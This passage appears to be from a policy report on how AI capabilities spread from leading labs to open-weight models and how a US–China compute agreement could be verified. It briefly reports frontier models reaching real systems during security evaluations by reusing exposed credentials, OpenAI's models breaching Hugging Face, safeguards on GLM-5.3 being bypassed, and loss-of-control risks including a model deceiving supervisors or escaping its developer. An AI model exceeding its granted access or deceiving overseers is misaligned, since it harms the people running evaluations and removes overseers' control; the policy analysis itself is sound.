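Published methods spread most easily, because anyone who reads the paper or copies the code gets the gain at once. A new method can improve a model without another large training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu) as saying that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. Leading companies slow the spread by keeping some of their best methods secret, but employees who change jobs take much of what they know with them.

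Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The student learns from good answers instead of having to discover them, so it needs less compute than the teacher did. A compute count can miss the compute used to train the teacher, as it can with synthetic data. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, writes that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on this.

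That conclusion is convenient for American politicians and companies, and it is hard to tell how much of the progress it explains. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for how a fairly small model could match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work. The company has been building language models since 2021. Both explanations can be true, since a laboratory needs skill to make good use of another model's answers. Distillation also requires the student model's developer to be able to query the teacher model, so a company can prevent it until release by keeping its model private.

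Cheaper hardware lowers the price of training and lets more people run models that others have trained. Training an image classifier to a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier. A threshold on training does not affect people who only run such models on their own cards.

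Stolen weights would remove the delay altogether. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about two hours to send over a fast office connection. The number of thefts is unknown because a successful thief has no reason to disclose one. Criminals can also get some of the benefit by buying access to a closed model from illegal resellers.

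### Months behind the frontier

Open-weight releases are the easiest of these channels to measure. Researchers take the score of a new open model, find the first closed model that reached the same score, and count the months between them. On its general index, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Tests of hacking ability give somewhat longer lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. The network had no active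 defenders. AISI also did not try hard to get the most out of the open models, so their true lag may be shorter.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks and found a similar lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and found that open models were further behind on the private ones. This is probably because developers can't practise on questions they have never seen.

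| What the test measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 |
| Public benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |
| Hacking, AISI, most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| Hacking, AISI, mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research, 2026 | 5.7 |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 |

AISI thinks the gap in hacking has narrowed, but the table as a whole shows no clear trend. All of these lags start from a closed model's public release. Developers use their models internally before that, so the lag behind the leading laboratories' internal models is longer.

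The House committee writes that the old assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated the lead at six to seven months, so the assumed length was about right. But such a lead isn't safe, because six months is very little time.

Once developers release weights, nobody can recall them. The committee notes that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimates that replacing one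 model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would have shown almost none of this use.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

If capabilities spread this fast, it might seem pointless to watch the leading laboratories in particular. Pilz and colleagues argue the opposite. They write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

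where *i* is the money spent on training compute, *f*ₕ converts money into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. One result is an access effect: a given performance costs less each year, so more groups can afford it. The other is a performance effect: a given budget buys more each year, and this applies to the largest budgets too.

Suppose a leader trains with 100 times as much compute as a follower, and efficiency triples each year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level after 4.2 years. By then the leader's efficiency has also risen 100-fold, so it is as far ahead as before. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first in the models of whoever spends the most. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large developers addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

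Followers are much closer than their computing power suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, with training compute that Epoch AI speculatively estimates at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about an eleventh of that compute. If efficiency triples and every developer's training compute grows fivefold each year, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute should be about 11 months behind, but Moonshot was less than six months behind. Distillation, borrowed methods and good engineering could all help explain the difference.

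When the frontier moves quickly, a lag of a few months can leave a large gap in ability. yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June, matching a closed model 3.4 months older. By then, the best closed model had reached 60. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models.

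The argument has exceptions. A specialised biology model can be dangerous without being large (see the section on training compute). Leaders also lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, leaving little room to improve. Some dangerous tasks may have a similar ceiling. Once a model can reliably guide someone through making a particular weapon, a better model would add little to the danger, and other developers would catch up.

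A user can also make up for a weaker model with more inference compute. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours with two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. The length of task that models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens gave a gain equal to about ten months of progress. If open models respond similarly, an attacker willing to pay for the extra tokens can make up the whole lag. Those tokens may not cost much. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

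### A fixed danger or a moving frontier

Negotiators can tie the line to a level of danger or to the position of the frontier, and diffusion causes trouble for both.

If governments had drawn a line in March 2023 at the ability of GPT-4, then the best model available, the line would have sat at a score of 126. In October 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, which scored 128. By August 2025 the smallest version of GPT-5 scored 141. The line would have covered a handful of laboratories at first, but within about two years it would have covered nearly every company that sold a language model.

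Expressing the same line in FLOP would not help, because the threshold would have to fall as fast as *R*. With efficiency tripling every year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would fall to 10^23 after 6.3 years, and university groups would need permission for their experiments. In the simple model of restraint, the share of its ordinary advantage that a state keeps (*s*) would shrink every year. A bargain that benefited both sides at the start might not be worth keeping by the fifth year. By then, companies like Airbnb would be using the models the line covers to answer guests' questions, and removing them would be expensive.

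GPT-4 also shows why regulators are tempted to let the line rise. Hardly anyone now thinks a model at that level is a serious danger, so a line fixed there would have imposed a heavy burden while preventing little harm. Heim and Koessler accept that it isn't obvious which way a compute threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the reasons to raise it include evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless, better defences, and the growing number of small developers who would have to comply.

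A line that moves with the frontier covers few models and leaves ordinary products alone, but the models that fall below it as it moves may still be dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that about five months later GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong capabilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

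Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open model for hacking so far. A rule limited to the few most advanced models would have covered Mythos Preview in April and might well have left out GLM-5.3 in September. Existing American policy has a similar gap. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk did not yet cover open ones.

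So a moving line is defensible only if the world is ready for each capability by the time the line passes it.

### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that governments should treat the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as a buffer, and use it to strengthen society's defences against misuse. She argued that keeping a capability from spreading gets harder every year and requires increasingly intrusive control over computing. AISI similarly describes the lag of open models as "preparation time" for defenders.

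Cybersecurity in 2026 is a fairly good test, and part of the result supports her. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Z.ai gave defenders a little more time in August by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In early November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

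Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The House committee describes a similar case in South Korea, where an attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large banks and other financial institutions within days.

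The rise began soon after GLM-5.3 became available, but the NCSC did not blame any one model, and the DeepSeek case suggests that attackers did not need the newest one. They exploited familiar kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The victims therefore had years to prepare, not just five months. A longer buffer would not have helped an organisation that was not using the time. This is a weakness in Toner's argument, and measuring the lag will not reveal it.

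Even organisations that do prepare face some disadvantages:

- Finding a flaw is quicker than repairing it, as the backlog in Anthropic's Glasswing ledger shows.
- Repairs give information to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.
- Defenders have to be careful with automation. A senior NCSC official warned that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

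A critic quoted by The Next Web says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. But open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models breached its systems.

Another buffer has now begun. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a comparable model starting sometime between April and July 2027. AISI warns that past lags may not predict how soon open models will match big jumps like this one.

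How much time defenders need depends on the defence. Five months is plenty to patch a browser, but it is short for developing, making and distributing a vaccine. Pilz and colleagues think some fields, including biotechnology, may favour the attacker so heavily that better models would still not protect people. They want governments to act early to restrict the spread of AI capabilities in these fields.

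### Whether the delay helps with loss of control

Toner's argument is about misuse, which requires a malicious user. A developer can keep the model away from such people for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which makes the buffer period before other developers catch up fairly safe. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, and the first people exposed to a model that might resist correction are those who train it. That danger therefore starts during training, before the buffer period begins.

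In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These incidents are a mild illustration of the risk that large developers face because they have early access to their own models. That risk didn't depend on how far behind the open models were.

The delay still has some value here. If the leader trains a model with a new and worrying tendency and keeps control of it, the leader has perhaps half a year to work out what went wrong and tell others before less careful developers reach the same point. Developers can learn a good deal from small failures in that time. Pilz and colleagues also suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to defend against harm from weaker ones, possibly including one that had escaped its developer. But both benefits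 depend on the leader keeping control of its own model, which is in doubt.

Rivals would also find it awkward to share the lessons, because explaining how a model came to deceive its supervisors might reveal how the developer trained it. That could speed up the spread of capabilities that the buffer is meant to stay ahead of.

For the severe form of loss of control, then, the time to adapt has to come before the training run, so someone has to delay the run. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain around six months by pausing alone, before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. That extra time is most of what the two governments could gain from each other, and each would want to be sure that the other was waiting.

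## Checking compliance without exposing military and commercial secrets

Suppose the United States and China agree that each must declare any training run above a set size before it begins, and must let monitors follow it. Neither country has to stop anything, but each gets some warning that the other is about to build a much more powerful model. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes this case in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on what the history of arms control implies for AI. He thinks the agreement could appeal to both governments if neither expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance. A country in the lead that does expect this has a reason to hide its runs, and better monitoring technology won't give it a reason to take part.

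The United States and China are a long way from such an agreement. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the mistrust around the talks, including accusations of AI theft. A government that suspects a rival of stealing its models will be reluctant to let that rival's inspectors into the building where it trains them.

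In Daley's version, national laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A secretariat run by both countries would compare those records with chip inventories and other evidence, and would ask to visit when it found a discrepancy.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' task into two parts, checking that declared work is what its owner claims and checking that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

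### How the size limit affects detection

Suppose the two governments set the limit at 10^26 FLOP, as California does. A training run of that size would take about 1.16 million chip-days on Nvidia's H100 chips, which each perform about 10^15 operations a second. The table shows how long data centres of different sizes would need for the run, alongside Scher and colleagues' rough judgements of how easily others could find them.

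| H100 chips, or equivalent | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 32 years | 116 days | Possibly very hard |

Real runs take longer because chips don't work at full speed throughout. At 10^26, any site that could finish within a few months would probably be visible to foreign intelligence, but at 10^24, where the MIRI draft would ban training, a site that might escape notice could finish in a few weeks. A rule that covers only very large runs can therefore rely much more on observation from outside. The table will go out of date as chips improve, since the same work will fit into a smaller building that uses less electricity.

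### What an inspector would learn

Most large data centres do several jobs at once. One with 60,000 chips might have 30,000 training a declared model, 20,000 running a commercial chatbot and 10,000 belonging to a defence ministry. Inspectors can check the declared run by examining only the first group. To show that there is no second run, the owner has to account for the other 30,000 chips as well, because they could also carry out a large run. The ministry's share alone could reach 10^26 operations in about four months.

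Daley lists several things a monitor might ask about and what else the monitor could learn from the answers. The table extends his list to the building described above.

| What inspectors ask | Why they need it | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips, and of what type | To calculate the most computing the site could do | How fast the country could expand military or commercial work, and where it is short of equipment |
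| Where the chips are | To visit them and check that they stay there | Which buildings to sabotage or bomb in a war |
| How the chips are connected | Large training runs need chips that constantly exchange results | How the developer designs its clusters, which competitors would like to copy |
| How much power they use, hour by hour | To check whether they are busy | When the laboratory runs experiments, how often equipment fails, and whether military work surges in a crisis |
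| What kind of work they do | To tell training from answering customers | Training methods, customers' data, or the subject of an intelligence analysis |

The last question is the most useful to an inspector and the most intrusive. Most of the methods below are meant to answer it without showing the inspector the work.

### Satellites, power meters and chip registers

Governments already watch data centres by satellite, and the largest are easy to spot. But a photograph of a roof doesn't show whether the chips underneath are training a model, serving customers or sitting idle. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six main layers of verification.

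Power use is more informative because it limits how much computing a site can have done. Baker and colleagues propose installing sensors in data centres and comparing total power use with the declared work. Power meters are ordinary technology, but there is not yet a reliable way to predict how much power a given AI workload should draw on a given cluster. Without one, an inspector may not be able to tell a hidden job from an inefficient one.

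Inspectors would use a register to find the sites they need to measure. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country would have 120 days to list the location, type, number and connections of the chips in every cluster above a small size. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a worldwide registry that records who has held each chip.

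An international register of AI chips is still a proposal, but it has a precedent in the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their missiles. New chips would be the easiest to register, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. It would be harder to find chips already sold and to track those made by China's growing domestic industry. The register would also be too slow to give warning by itself, since 100,000 chips could finish a whole training run between two updates.

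### Logs that nobody can secretly change

A tamper-evident log records what the chips did each hour. Each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if anyone later changes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. If the operator gives inspectors the latest fingerprint every day, it can keep the log private but can't rewrite past entries undetected. This technology is old and reliable, but it only proves that nobody has changed the entries since, not that they were true when they were recorded.

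Inspectors can deal with this by repeating some of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals in which they take records from a sample of chips and check them on a neutral cluster that both countries trust. They don't need to repeat much. If a log has 1,000 segments and 50 are false, an inspector who reruns 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment:

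1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

The sample covers only logged work, so inspectors would still need power readings and chip counts to look for unlogged work. The neutral cluster would also have to hold parts of the training data and the model, which the developer most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the remaining tasks, along with developing better tests for code and data designed to deceive the people rerunning the work.

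### Chips that report their own use

A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement about the software it is running. This is called attestation, and cloud companies already sell a version of it as part of confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the company that owns the machine. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) tested its system in Microsoft's commercial cloud on an H100 in confidential computing mode, so the basic function exists on a chip that developers use for frontier AI.

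This approach would have to withstand much more under a treaty, because the chip's owner would be the party under suspicion, with a state's resources and unlimited time alone with the hardware. China and the United States would also each have to trust statements signed by the other's chips. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the approach's severe security problems, and warn that states may have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

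One way around this is to put the monitoring equipment outside the chip. In a design called FlexHEG, a small, separate processor sits with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, checks the data passing in and out, and erases its secret keys if someone breaks in. The processor could count operations and confirm that the total stayed below a limit. Both countries could inspect its design without trusting the AI chip. Baker and colleagues think some devices of this general kind could be fitted to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need new hardware.

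FlexHEG is a proposal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025, more than a year after that estimate appeared, they knew of no significant progress since. Their draft relies on inspectors with continuous access to the chips until such devices are ready, and it would require any chips that inspectors can't check to be switched off.

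### Proofs that disclose only compliance

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. Ideally, a laboratory would prove that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations, and the inspector would learn nothing about the model, the data or the method.

Researchers have built such proofs for some AI tasks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts them by what they prove:

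- that a particular model produced a particular answer
- that a developer carried out each step of training or fine-tuning on the stated data
- that the training or the finished model has some property, which can be much cheaper to prove than every step

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to what a treaty needs. Its proof discloses only fingerprints of the model and data, some budgets, and whether the developer followed a stated policy. But it only covers fine-tuning that changes a small part of the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it takes far longer, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the one before. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats an earlier judgement that the method is too inefficient for checking large training runs.

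*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids much of this overhead by proving a different statement. The developer commits to the model's parameters without revealing them, then proves the model's score on a set of text. An auditor could use this proof to confirm a performance claim, but it doesn't show how many operations the training took. Even a perfect proof about one training run can't rule out a second, undeclared run. To do that, inspectors need to count every chip and account for what each one did. Cryptography can therefore make an inspection less intrusive, but it can't replace the search for undeclared chips.

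For the next few years, states would probably learn more from people than from this hardware. Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. These could begin with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

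### When better monitoring is also better spying

Daley starts from Coe and Vaynman's point that inspections expose secrets, and adds that AI makes each piece of disclosed information more valuable to the side that receives it. He therefore disagrees that checking compliance is an engineering problem that will shrink as the tools improve.

Even if each laboratory reports only its total computing use every week, a series of reports may show how often it runs big experiments. Records of broken chips may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine either with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers, and can store the data until it has a better model to analyse them. The inspected state therefore has to consider what its rival might work out in five years as well as today.

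Daley thinks fear of spying and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite this doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make agreement harder.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitors must be able to separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, and the inspected state must be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore everything else is not enough. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that filtering works across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

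Scher and colleagues' draft would fail this test. Inspectors at a suspected site may pass on only what is relevant, but the treaty's technical body must give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. This is understandable, because each government will want to do its own analysis, and one that receives only the word "compliant" has to trust whoever built the device that produced it. Filtering moves some of the distrust from the inspectors to the equipment. That may be progress, because engineers from both countries can take a device apart together before anyone installs it, but some distrust would remain.

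### Three inspections or seven

Even excellent equipment leaves some uncertainty, and how much to accept is a political decision. Daley's example is the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Science did not determine either number, which depended on how much doubt and how much spying each side would accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, partly over other matters such as inspection procedures, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

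Some invented numbers show why the dispute was hard to settle on technical grounds. Suppose there were 40 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. They would catch a single secret test 7.5% of the time with three inspections and 17.5% of the time with seven. If there were five secret tests, their chances of catching at least one would be about 34% and 64%. Seven inspections are better than three, but nobody could prove that seven were enough or that three were too few. AI negotiators may have a harder problem, because one undeclared training run might be enough to produce the model a rival fears, whereas a country usually needs several nuclear tests to develop its weapons.

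Negotiators would have to decide what size of undeclared training run the system must detect, how reliably and how soon. Daley expects opponents to treat every conceivable way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible, as opponents of the test ban did with a real but difficult technique for muffling explosions. Scher and colleagues' draft allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, compared with the three or seven proposed in the test ban talks. Each inspection requires consensus on a council that includes the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious, but the other government would still not know what was at the site.

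Despite all this, Daley thinks monitoring training compute is defensible in the near term. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He doesn't expect this to last, given the gains from inference compute and better algorithms.

These two parts of his argument are consistent if the agreement is modest. If the parties only have to declare their runs, a missed run means less warning, and governments can tolerate some doubt. If the agreement is a ban meant to prevent extinction, opponents can argue that even one missed run is unacceptable, and the loop Daley describes becomes much harder to stop. But the loop is a prediction, and some arms control agreements have avoided it. The 1963 treaty did so by covering only the tests that both sides could check without inspectors. A declaration rule limited to runs of 10^26 FLOP or more would copy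 that solution but would ignore all smaller runs.

Verification also has to be fast. Daley points out that an agreement gives no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government has five days to answer a request for an explanation, and inspectors get access within 24 hours once the council approves a visit. Those steps could take six days plus the council's deliberations, for a run that 100,000 chips could finish in 12 days at full speed. Daley therefore wants evidence to arrive continuously during training, and penalties, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access, to be agreed in advance.

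### Military data centres

The simplest way to protect military secrets is to exempt military data centres, as the EU exempts military AI from its AI Act. In the declared-run case, this would defeat much of the agreement's purpose, because either government could carry out its largest runs in an exempt building and each would expect the other to do so. An exemption might even encourage the military to take over civilian projects, because a laboratory working for the defence ministry could train in secret.

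Including these sites would create a different problem, because a rival would learn where they are, how large they are and perhaps when they are busiest. Sudden activity at an intelligence agency's data centre could reveal that it was preparing for an operation. The draft's rule that operators must switch off chips nobody can verify would be especially hard to accept, since a dispute over inspection might shut down military computers during a crisis.

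Scher and colleagues suggest a compromise in which sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. The parties would still have to verify that nobody was doing dangerous AI work there. They admit that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if people see them as unfair. A more immediate problem is that the sites a rival worried about most would depend on automated monitoring, which is the least developed part of the system and so the hardest to trust.

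Restricting what a military site can physically do looks more promising. With the algorithms of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model. A defence ministry whose chips had only slow connections could still use AI to analyse pictures or plan supplies, but it would struggle to train a very large model. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the data passing through them. They would still have to visit the site, and new training methods might need less communication between chips.

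Separating military and commercial work would also help. The 1991 missile treaty barred the two sides from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, which made both easier to monitor. Governments could keep military computing out of the buildings where companies carry out declared runs, so that inspectors of a commercial run would never be near military work. But armed forces already rely on commercial cloud companies, and a building used only by the military is an obvious target.

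A small exemption might be tolerable. A site with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, so the parties could exempt a few such sites if they also limited the total number of exempt chips. The same site could reach 10^24 operations in 12 days, so a limit that low would leave no comparable room for an exemption, and the parties would have to expose more of their military computing.

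### Changing the limit and leaving the agreement

No fixed limit would stay suitable for long. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit, using broad tests of ability. The panel would lower it when a new model matched an older one's performance with less training compute. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a technical body would also test newly trained models to see whether the limits needed to change. The draft includes an emergency procedure and a review conference every three years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, developers would need 27 times less compute for the same performance by the first conference, unless the draft's restrictions on research had slowed that progress.

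Lowering the limit to keep up would make verification harder. After about four years at that rate, the limit would fall from 10^26 to 10^24, and inspectors would be looking for sites that Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could find. The new hardware would have to be ready by then, which is possible if the estimate of two to five years is right and someone starts soon.

None of the earlier treaties Finke examined specifies conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. He recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out when it would be safe to loosen the limits. If the parties still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues set no end date and suggest lifting restrictions only when certain conditions are met, including years of success in making AI systems reliably follow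 human intentions.

The proposals differ most on withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement begins to catch up. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still sabotage or attack its AI projects afterwards.

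That would discourage withdrawal, but it might discourage signing too. A government that wanted to leave because it believed its rival was cheating would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first. Finke's clause is easier to accept but gives less protection, since four months is about the time 10,000 chips would need to complete the run in this case. The departing state would still have to declare its runs during those months, and its notice would be a warning, but the rival would have to guess what the departing state planned to train afterwards.

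## Combined tests, and cooperation without a line

Daley's declared-run agreement and MIRI's draft treaty both depend on a single measure, the size of a training run. Negotiators could instead combine several measures, write rules for companies rather than models, or single out systems that have several worrying properties.

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a general model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it to businesses for writing code and answering customers. An army runs a copy on its classified network. The company's researchers find that the model can plan and run AI experiments for days with almost no help, and they start using it to develop its successor. A line based on military use would cover only the army's copy, even though the work most likely to lead to a loss of control is happening at the company.

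### Compute first, then a capability test

Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach uses compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones to restrict. The EU's AI Act works in a loosely similar way, since a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise.

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and ten of them are dangerous. (All the numbers here are invented.) A compute threshold covers nine of the ten, along with half of the harmless models. A capability test of the covered models then correctly flags eight of the nine dangerous ones and wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless ones.

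| Rule covers a model if it is | Dangerous models covered, out of 10 | Harmless models covered, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the compute threshold | 9 | 45 |
| Above the threshold and dangerous according to the test | 8 | 9 |
| Above the threshold or dangerous according to the test | Nearly 10 | 54 |

Requiring both conditions spares 36 harmless models that the compute threshold alone would restrict. It also lets through one additional dangerous model, because each stage misses some. A government that fears extinction would probably prefer restricting models that meet either condition and accept the false alarms, though evaluators would then have to test every model.

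The company's model is well above any likely threshold, so evaluators would test it and find that it can do AI research. The limits would then apply to every copy, including those that answer customers' questions. The company might offer businesses a version that refuses research tasks, which would help those businesses if the safeguards held. It might also use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on the large one's answers, and evaluators would not test that model.

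A rival government can estimate the compute from outside, but it needs access to the model to repeat the capability test. It could therefore establish that the model should have gone to evaluators, but it would have to trust their verdict.

### Rules for the largest developers

The policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead regulating the few companies that develop the most powerful AI. Their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggests identifying these companies by something like their annual spending on AI research and development. Many of the dangers of frontier AI depend on company practices, such as how well a laboratory guards its models against theft and what it lets them do internally. Bank regulators similarly supervise a whole bank, not just its individual loans.

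This corrects several faults of a compute threshold. Nobody has to decide whether synthetic data counts towards a model's total compute, and a developer can't escape the duties by training a smaller model or by letting it reason for longer. The duties also apply before a training run starts. In the example, the company would have to manage the risks of its automated research even if the model had never crossed a threshold.

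The approach still misses dangerous models from small developers, such as a specialised biology model, and it covers harmless work by big spenders, such as a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software. California's SB 53 reduces the second error by combining the two kinds of test. Its strictest duties apply only to developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote about domestic regulation, and their idea would work differently as an agreement between two rivals. Its one real attraction is that each government already knows the names of the other's leading laboratories, so a treaty could list them. But a spending threshold would treat the two countries differently, because a billion dollars pays for more engineers in Shenzhen than in San Francisco. A government could also move a project into a state laboratory with a secret budget. The army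 in the example is only a customer, so the rule would cover its copy of the model only if the seller's duties still applied on the classified network, and the seller may not be able to see what the model does there.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

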